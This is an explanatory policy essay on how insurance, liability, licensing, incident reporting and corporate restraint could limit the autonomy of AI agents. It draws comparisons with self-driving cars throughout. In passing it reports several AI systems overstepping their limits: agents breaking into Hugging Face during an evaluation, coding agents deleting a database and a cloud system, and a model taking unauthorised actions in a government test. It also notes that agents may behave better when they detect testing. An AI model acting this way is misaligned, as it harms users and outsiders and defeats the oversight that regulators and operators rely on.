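Some insurers have moved to exclude AI from their coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to businesses' general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer their own exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them yet.

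An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not thousands of losses from one AI provider's mistake. Ordinary insurance works because customers' accidents are mostly independent, unlike the failures of identical agents.

Insurance exclusions may make agents safer if companies notice that they will bear the excluded losses themselves, but a business that doesn't read its policy won't notice.

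Other insurers see a new market. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses each system before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded the same year, audits agents against its own safety standard and links insurance to the results. These businesses give companies a financial reason to adopt safeguards, but they are too new to show whether customers with better safeguards have fewer losses.

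In the invoice example, fraud costs the firm $2,000 a month if the clerk reads the approval prompts and $10,000 if the clerk doesn't. An insurer that could tell whether the clerk reads them would charge the careless firm five times as much, before adding its own costs. If it couldn't tell, and half its customers were careless, it would have to charge everyone about $6,000 a month, and careful firms would have little reason to buy the policy. A tight limit on what the agent can spend is much easier to verify than a clerk's attention, so insurers are likely to reward access limits more than human approval.

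Insurers also need data on losses. Swiss Re had this data for Waymo's cars, but nobody has a reliable count of incidents involving AI agents. Insurers also don't always want sellers to pay more. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members write nearly 63% of the country's property and casualty insurance, signed the brief supporting Tesla's appeal.

### Proof, contracts, size and delay

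Even a well-written liability rule adds little to f if victims can't prove what happened. McGee's car recorded what it had detected, but the two sides still disagreed over whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking. They also disputed Tesla's handling of the data, although the judge rejected the claim that the company had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Agents often keep detailed logs, which should make their actions easier to trace than a driver's. Victims will find it harder to show that a different design would have prevented the mistake. The EU directive partly deals with this by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence.

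Contracts are a more serious obstacle for users. In a lawsuit over Tesla's marketing of driver assistance, a judge sent four of the five original plaintiffs to private arbitration because of agreements they had accepted. OpenAI's terms for individual users have limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the fees the user paid over the previous year. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, however much damage the agent did. Such terms don't bind outsiders like Hugging Face, and the EU directive bars companies from using contracts to escape its rules. Large business customers can also negotiate better terms.

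Liability fails for the largest harms because no company could pay for them. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, which would cover only slightly more than the Benavides verdict. Governments could require more insurance, or make AI companies share the cost of a disaster, as American nuclear operators must.

Gabriel Weil proposes another solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, so companies would pay for the risk while they still had the money. The Hugging Face break-in could be such a case. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and experts' estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred.

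Delay weakens liability in every case. The Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in North America before the appeal began. For a company that discounts future costs by 10% a year, a dollar due in seven years costs 51 cents today. Managers who expect to leave before then may care even less. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default within months, so a court could easily be judging a version of an agent that no longer exists. An insurer can respond sooner by raising its price at the next renewal, but only if the company has to buy insurance or chooses to.

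## Can regulators grade, license and recall AI agents?

A regulator can set conditions before a company sells a product and change them when something goes wrong, whereas a court judges the product after it has hurt someone, often years later. Cars have graded levels of automation, advertising rules, permits for particular roads, and crash reports that can lead to recalls. Governments could adapt all of these to AI agents. So far they have done the most on incident reporting and very little about the settings that control how much an agent does unchecked.

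### Certificates of autonomy

Feng and colleagues, who sorted agents by the role left to the user, propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company. The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate if it later gave the agent a new tool, such as one that can alter a database.

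To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest starting with no human help. If the agent reaches a pass mark on a set of tasks, it is at Level 5. If it doesn't, a person begins approving or refusing its actions, then answering its questions, and so on, until the agent passes. The level is the least involvement with which it succeeds. Suppose an assessor gives the invoice-paying agent 100 invoices and gets these invented results:

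| Person's role | Invoices handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Observer (Level 5) | 86 |
| Approver (Level 4) | 91 |
| Consultant (Level 3) | 97 |

This agent is Level 3 if the pass mark is 95, Level 4 if it is 90, and Level 5 if it is 85. Feng and colleagues leave the pass mark open, so whoever chooses it largely chooses the grade. The test also counts only successes, so an agent that leaves three invoices unpaid scores the same as one that pays three fraudsters. An assessor would need a separate test of how much damage the agent does when it fails.

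Under the car scale, a seller benefits from a high level in its advertisements and a low one when regulators assign duties. Elon Musk promised buyers "Level 5" hardware, but Tesla told crash investigators that limits on where Autopilot could run didn't apply to Level 2 systems. If an outsider set the level, companies couldn't understate it to regulators, but they might push harder for a high one, because an official Level 5 certificate would be a better advertisement than their own claim. Feng and colleagues intend the certificate to limit an agent's autonomy, but customers may well take a higher level as a sign of a better product.

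Users can also change the settings after the test. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in mid-2026 started with permission checks bypassed, so a certificate for the default setting would have been wrong for those sessions. An issuer could instead grade each agent at its least supervised setting, but then most coding agents would get the top level and buyers would learn little from the grade. Otherwise the maker would have to lock the agent at its certified level, which customers would dislike.

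### Reading the code instead

Running an agent to see what it does is expensive and can be dangerous. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried rating agents by reading the code around the model. Three researchers examined ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and rated each one low, middle or high on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its parts are coordinated, whether it consults a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing. Seven of the ten got the most autonomous of the three ratings on whether they consult a person.

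The raters agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most about coordination (0.67) and consulting people (0.65), and least about the actions an agent can take (0.30). The low score for actions is a serious weakness for a regulator, because an agent's possible actions largely determine how much harm it could do. Rating was difficult partly because developers can add their own tools to the framework. Some of the applications were also platforms where users decide how much autonomy to give the agents they build, so no single level applied.

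Code inspection can show that an approval step exists, but not whether anyone reads the approval requests. Cihon and colleagues also couldn't say whether an agent that asks for approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that asks only after trying several tools. Inspection would still be an inexpensive first check that could catch a company claiming its agent always asks before spending money when the code has no such step.

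### Tying levels to liability

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes using autonomy levels to help decide who pays for harm. Its model is Britain's law on self-driving cars. Users would bear most of the liability for agents at the lower of its five levels, and developers would take on more as users lost control. Unlike Feng and colleagues, Interface counts an agent's access to outside tools and the breadth of its tasks towards its level, so a calculator that runs all day unsupervised wouldn't rank near the top.

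Interface expects developers to respond by choosing a lower level with explicit control points, such as user approval for financial transactions. They might, but the record of cars and approval prompts suggests this could backfire. Mercedes retreated from Level 3 to Level 2, and an agent company could similarly keep a prompt that almost nobody reads in order to qualify for a lower level. The rule would work only if the level depended on how well people supervised the agent in practice.

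But Interface also recognizes that users of the most autonomous agents might deploy them carelessly if they never had to pay, so it wants both sides to keep some responsibility. It acknowledges that there is little evidence from Britain yet, because self-driving cars weren't in use on British roads when the brief was written.

### Rules about advertising

Consumer-protection law already covers false claims about AI. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC said the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software it said could replace sales and customer-service staff on the phone. That case mostly concerned promises about earnings and refunds, and the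 agency said some customers lost as much as $250,000.

The case closest to a false claim of autonomy involved investors. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to complete online purchases by itself. They alleged that its real automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. If that is true, customers were getting more human involvement than they had been told about, which made the product less likely to run out of control.

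Laws against false product names and claims are a poor fit for the risk that agents pose. Tesla called a car "Full Self-Driving" even though a driver had to watch it, so a rule requiring truthful names could address the problem. When Amazon advertises a model that can run for days "without intervention", the claim seems to be true. But a customer might take "can run unattended" to mean "is safe to leave unattended", and an ordinary ban on false statements may not cover that inference.

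No American or European rule appears to reserve words like "autonomous" for AI agents that have passed a test. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act will do this for certain terms applied to cars. A similar rule for agents would first need to define "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that researchers still disagree about what an agent is. It notes that OpenAI's definition stresses working independently for the user, while Anthropic's stresses a model directing its own process. It also cites a study in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over.

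A disclosure rule could be more useful to regulators than a list of forbidden words. A company that advertised its agent as able to work unattended would have to publish how many unattended sessions the agent ran and how many times it caused serious unrequested harm in them. Tesla's safety statistics show why the regulator would have to set the counting method.

### Licensing an agent for a domain

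A self-driving car's permit covers certain roads, speeds and weather. An agent's operating domain would instead consist of the things it can reach and how much it can do to them. For the invoice agent, a licence might look like this:

| Limit | Allowed | Needs further permission |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The firm's email and one bank account | Any other account |
| Spending | Up to $5,000 per payment | Larger payments |
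| Systems | Purchase orders and a copy of the supplier records | The live supplier database |
| Reversibility | Drafts, and payments the firm can cancel | Irreversible payments to new suppliers |

An inspector could test most of these limits by trying to break them. A regulator could also tighten one limit without changing the others, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways but let its city service continue.

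Agents would be cheaper to test than cars. To be 95% confident that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than one task in 10,000, an assessor needs about 30,000 test tasks without any serious harm. Software can do these tasks in parallel, whereas cars have to be physically driven. But the result applies only to tasks like those in the test. Attackers will invent others, and a capable agent may behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

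The bigger difficulty is scale. California's DMV licenses a handful of companies whose products all do one job, driving, while a general agent might do thousands of jobs for millions of people. No agency could approve every combination of job and user, but one could license a short list of dangerous powers, such as moving large sums of money or changing the controls of a power station, and exempt ordinary work.

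No government seems to license general agents this way. Interface pointed out in 2025 that agents had no equivalent of Britain's authorisation for self-driving cars, and asked whether agents at Interface's own highest level should need one in risky settings. The nearest equivalent in the United States may be voluntary checks by outside verifiers. States are building markets for these checks, which cover problems such as unreliable business agents, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

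### Three federal bills

Members of Congress have focused on licensing or inspecting the models that agents are built on. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law, as they stood on December 4, 2026.

| Bill | Stage | Who would test models | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Revised from a July bill | Independent verifiers | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
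| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Announced December 3 | Independent verifiers | Approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards, and power to block release |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, would also have evaluators test models before a company used them internally. This matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Companies would also face civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which quotes Jacobs calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".

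More is public about the July version of the FRONTIER Act. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that duties grew with a company's size. Every frontier developer had to report incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years also had to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending had to retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment, a requirement that would have applied to about five companies.

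These thresholds depend on the model and its maker, and little on how autonomous a product is. Claude Code uses the same models whether it asks a person to approve each command or leaves the decision to a second model. A licence for the model would therefore not normally stop Anthropic from changing which of these is the default, unless the regulator attached a condition about it. A company like Replit, which sells an agent but may never train a frontier model, could fall outside the rules.

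The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating autonomy itself. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a way to prohibit fully automated AI research. The requirement may not apply to a customer's coding agent, and "meaningful" would have to be defined so that an approval prompt that users ignore doesn't count.

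Even without any of these laws, the federal government has some influence over releases. In 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the Trump administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress describes this clearance as formalising government approval for public releases. Later that month, the GPT-5.6 Sol version took two unauthorised actions against outsiders in a test by the British AI Security Institute. The test had unusual conditions, but it illustrates that a government can clear a model and still know little about how it will behave as an agent with particular tools and instructions.

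### Reporting what went wrong

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers.

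SB 53's definition is narrow, mostly requiring death, bodily injury or the kind of catastrophe that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Replit agent that deleted a customer's database would not have qualified. The Hugging Face break-in is less clear-cut, because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes such deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills, but the evaluation was not designed to make them escape.

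The EU AI Act requires two groups of companies to report serious incidents. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and a voluntary code gives them five days for a serious security breach. Providers of high-risk systems will normally have 15 days, or less after a death, but this duty will cover little until the delayed high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. The European definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property as well as to people, so it covers some events that California's misses. It would still leave out most of the small failures that could give early warning of a large one.

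NHTSA's crash reports helped investigators find patterns in Autopilot's failures, but they lacked the mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Act seems to require companies to report how much work their agents did without incident. California will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027, so outsiders may learn less from it than they did from NHTSA's redacted reports. Incident reports would be more useful if they included the agent's permission setting, whether a person approved the harmful action, and how many sessions ran with the same setting that month.

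### Who could order a feature withdrawn?

In Europe, national authorities can require a company to fix, withdraw or recall an AI system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. No US agency can recall software agents the way NHTSA can recall cars. California can fine a company under SB 53, but to take its model off the market the state would need a court order under another law. The July FRONTIER Act would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50.

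A hosted feature is easy to withdraw once somebody has the authority to do it. The model runs on the company's computers, so the company can remotely switch off a setting for every customer, as Anthropic can with auto mode.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters. After release, the developer can't disable the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. The same is true of open-source software built around a model. When Cihon and colleagues wrote their paper, one such project, AutoGen, had more than 5,100 separate copies on the code-sharing site GitHub, and over 2,300 other projects depended on it. Its maintainers could publish a safer version but couldn't make anyone install it.

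In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. A company that hosts its model could comply fairly cheaply, but it is hard to see how one that had released its weights could comply at all. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball distinguishes hosted models from open-weight releases, which would let lawmakers write different rules for each.

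A regulator's main chance to act on open weights is before release. A 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would have banned deployment, including open-source release, until the developer complied with a federal testing programme. The penalty would have been at least $1 million a day. Such a rule would prevent some irreversible mistakes, but it would also delay researchers and small companies who choose open models because nobody can withdraw them.

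### The case against regulating autonomy

Regulators may be too slow. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. When the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bill. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, far longer than Anthropic took to change Claude Code's default. Even if the act were signed in January 2027, it would change little until mid-2028.

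Regulators also lack good tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewing OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, objects that the blueprint's most important requirements rely on methods that don't exist yet. The opinion article in the Washington Examiner also describes this gap but proposes that the government license private verifiers to develop the tests. But a verifier has a reason not to upset a company that hires and pays it.

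The largest companies can also shape the rules. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. It is reasonable to discount a company's advice about how strictly it should be regulated, even though its objections to a bill can be honest.

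Different rules in each state could add costs without adding safety. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal framework is worthwhile only if it replaces state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. A draft federal bill in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the bill could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. Proposals have since moved away from overriding state laws. The patchwork argument is stronger for agents than for robotaxis, because a company sells agents from the same servers to customers everywhere. But replacing SB 53 with a weaker law would remove one of the few reporting duties that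 exist.

Restrictions can also lead to deaths when the more autonomous product is safer. By Waymo's estimates, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would. A rule that left 100 million of those miles to human drivers would have led to roughly 310 more injury crashes. Restricting AI agents would mostly waste people's time, though the harm could be greater where an agent would have found security flaws before attackers did.

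The objection with the most direct evidence is that a regulator may require the wrong kind of oversight. Going by Anthropic's experiment, a law that replaced the automated reviewer with a person approving each command would have let through 794 more of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is large.

This is a much stronger argument against laws that require a particular method than against laws that require a particular result. A regulator could require an agent's safeguards, whatever they are, to stop a set share of dangerous actions planted by an independent tester, while blocking few harmless ones. The regulator would have to keep changing the planted actions, or companies would train their safeguards to recognise the test.

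## Will companies and their customers limit autonomy without being made to?

Companies sometimes hold back a product they could sell. Google dropped a highway driving assistant in the early 2010s, Ford limited hands-free driving to highways it had mapped, and in late 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model. No regulator ordered any of this. But Google's rivals sold similar assistants, and Anthropic's delay hardly affects how autonomous today's agents are.

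### Google's abandoned highway assistant

In the fall of 2012, Google asked employees from outside its self-driving team to try a system on the freeway part of their commute. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the trial. The volunteers promised to keep watching the road. Each drove a Lexus onto the freeway, settled into a lane and switched the system on.

The volunteers liked Google's self-driving car. One said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But another turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. Google considered adding features to keep drivers engaged, but the research on how quickly people take over was discouraging. Some participants in one NHTSA study needed up to 17 seconds, and a car at 65 mph travels about 1,600 feet in that time.

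John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, said the company ended its trial of semi-autonomous car technology after an employee fell asleep while the car was moving at around 55 mph, according to Business Insider. The trial had lasted only a few weeks, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*.

With this decision, Google gave up an early product. Krafcik told reporters that the company had seen highway driving as a quick way to get on the market (Reuters' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature*). Waymo didn't open a driverless taxi service to the public until 2020. Supervised driving reached the market despite Google's warnings. Google described the problem at a TED conference in June 2015, according to GoAuto's *Tesla ignored autonomous car warning*, and published its account of the trial that October, the same month Tesla switched on Autopilot's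 steering for its customers.

Waiting was easier for Google than for a carmaker, because Google earned its money from advertising and had no cars to sell. It also chose a more autonomous product than driver assistance, and kept it off the market for years. By 2015 Google had a commercial reason to stress the dangers of driver assistance, since other companies were selling it, but Waymo later released video of the drivers' behaviour.

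### Anthropic's delays

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that more capable agents with similar flaws could do catastrophic damage.

On November 30 he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced several steps by Anthropic. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend and value. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026),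 Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse weren't good enough. It had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help make future models more capable.

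Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, think these steps will gain little time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates from the group's model of AI progress.

| Step | Estimated effect on timing | Effect on agents already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | None |
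| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | None |
| Pause in general releases | No estimate | Customers keep using current models for longer |

The training delay has so little effect partly because other research continues. The 14-day wait also does little because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. That estimate uses the same AI Futures model, so it isn't independent confirmation. Lifland's group wants a much longer pause, but even if its estimates of these delays are several times too low, the steps would add far less than the extra "year or two" that Amodei thought could greatly reduce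 the risk.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for the next stage. Outsiders can't rule that out, but it is harder to explain the company's staffing changes that way. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others.

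After the announcement, Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, less than two weeks after the company went public. This is some evidence that caution doesn't have to lower a share price, but the delay was short, and investors may have taken it as a sign that Anthropic's next model would be very powerful.

### What employees want

Some of the pressure for restraint comes from inside the companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones, and have struggled to control them in tests. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want their companies to stop training new models. Researchers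 also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in supports that second point.

The employees are anonymous and may not be typical of their colleagues. But companies compete hard for AI researchers, so staff who threaten to leave can influence a decision that customers know nothing about. Amodei relies on this competition in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. That is his own account,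 and he doesn't name the practices or companies.

### Slower models, equally autonomous products

Delaying a model limits how capable future agents will be, but it doesn't make today's agents ask for approval more often or reach fewer accounts. While Anthropic was slowing its next model, it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, so its agent was doing more unsupervised. Both decisions could be right if the automated reviewer works as well as Anthropic's experiment suggests. But a customer who heard that Anthropic was being more cautious could easily assume that its agent was also doing less unsupervised.

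The pause in releases indirectly limits autonomy somewhat, because customers would probably let a better model work alone for longer. But its stated purpose is to stop people from misusing the models. A classifier that catches a criminal asking for help with a cyberattack may not stop an agent from deleting its user's database.

Anthropic's limit on internal use is a more relevant example, because it restricted a powerful model while the company improved its monitoring and controls. A company could do something similar for customers by releasing a new model with limited access at first and widening it as evidence of safe use accumulated.

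### Business customers

A private car owner both decides how to use Autopilot and enjoys its convenience. In a business, different people can fill those roles. Anthropic and OpenAI let an organisation's administrators forbid the riskiest settings in their coding agents, so that a programmer who is tired of approval prompts can't turn them off. Administrators have good reason to forbid these settings, because they don't lose time to the prompts and may be blamed for a disaster.

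Large customers can also demand changes before they buy, such as better logs or a higher limit on the seller's liability, and their security teams can refuse a product outright. But a review at purchase quickly goes out of date. A firm that approved Claude Code in early 2026, when the product asked for approval before most actions by default, could have been running auto mode by November unless an administrator had locked the setting.

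Some firms have restricted AI tools after a security incident. Samsung banned employees from using generative AI tools on company devices in 2023 after staff uploaded sensitive code to ChatGPT, Bloomberg reported. In an internal survey, 65% of respondents thought such tools were a security risk. Samsung was worried about leaks from a chatbot, not about an agent acting alone, but the case shows that a large firm can quickly withdraw access when its own secrets are at stake.

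A closer example comes from Amazon, which uses its own coding agent, Kiro. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that one of Amazon's cloud services was disrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro make changes and the agent deleted and recreated part of the system. Amazon blamed user error, saying an engineer had broader permissions than expected. It began requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems. The newspaper also reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, which suggests that managers can want tighter controls on an agent while also wanting more use of it.

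Other customers, such as the businesses that adopted auto mode while it was still optional, push for more autonomy. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many organisations lock their settings, so it is hard to tell which group is larger. But many organisations must leave their settings unlocked, because so many Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Business customers will probably do most to limit autonomy when they would suffer the harm themselves. Samsung, for example, protected its code, and Amazon protected its cloud service. A firm has less reason to pay for limits that protect strangers, such as restrictions on whom its agent can email.

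### Why one company's restraint may not last

The effect of competition depends on how many customers leave a cautious seller. Suppose two companies each sell an agent to 100 customers and earn $1,000 from each. Adding checks would save a seller $100 per customer in legal claims and repairs, but if only one seller adds them, 30 of its customers switch to the other. The table gives one company's profit.

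| | Rival has few checks | Rival adds checks |
|---|---|---|
| Company has few checks | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| Company adds checks | $77,000 | $110,000 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more with few checks. Both companies therefore choose few checks and earn $100,000 each, although each would earn $110,000 if both added checks. If only nine customers would switch, a company would earn more by adding checks even if its rival didn't. OpenAI's Codex still starts with more approval prompts than Claude Code, so real customers may not be as quick to leave as in this example. They can also turn the prompts off instead of leaving.

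The same problem applies to slowing AI development, where a leader with a close rival has more reason to cut precautions. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also admits that Anthropic influences other companies most when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy encourages rivals to race on capability as well as safety, which is not worth it if even the best company's precautions are inadequate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of commercial competition but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition.

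### Agreements between competitors

If the two sellers in the example could agree to add checks, each would earn $10,000 more, and their agents would do less harm. Carmakers made a roughly similar voluntary commitment in 2016, when twenty of them promised NHTSA and IIHS to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new American cars by September 2022. All twenty had done so by 2023, without waiting for a federal rule. But the carmakers were agreeing to give customers an extra feature, while the AI sellers would be agreeing to offer agents with less autonomy.

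American competition law makes that kind of agreement risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they sell. Good intentions do not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures.

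AI companies have already run into this problem. A lawsuit in September 2026 accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly welcomed the proposal in Amodei's September essay, but their praise is weak evidence of a secret deal.

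AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has also questioned the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse and propose structuring safety talks without an exemption (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that charge a flat subscription could also profit from agreeing to make every agent slower and cheaper to run.

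A narrower agreement would be easier to defend under antitrust law. Companies could adopt a common test of how many dangerous actions an agent's safeguards stop, publish the results, and each decide separately how much autonomy to sell. *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) includes a debate over whether existing law already allows enough cooperation on safety or agencies need to issue clearer guidance. Guidance would help cautious lawyers approve a shared test, but the test would limit autonomy only if customers cared about the results.

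Six AI companies signed a safety accord with President Trump on September 29. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Better audits could reveal an unsafe setting, but the company could still keep selling it.

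A law that set the same minimum for every seller would avoid the antitrust problem and bind companies that would never sign a voluntary agreement. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination will need government support. Such a law would be harder to apply to foreign developers. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so customers who disliked the American limits might not have to wait long for a comparable model without them.
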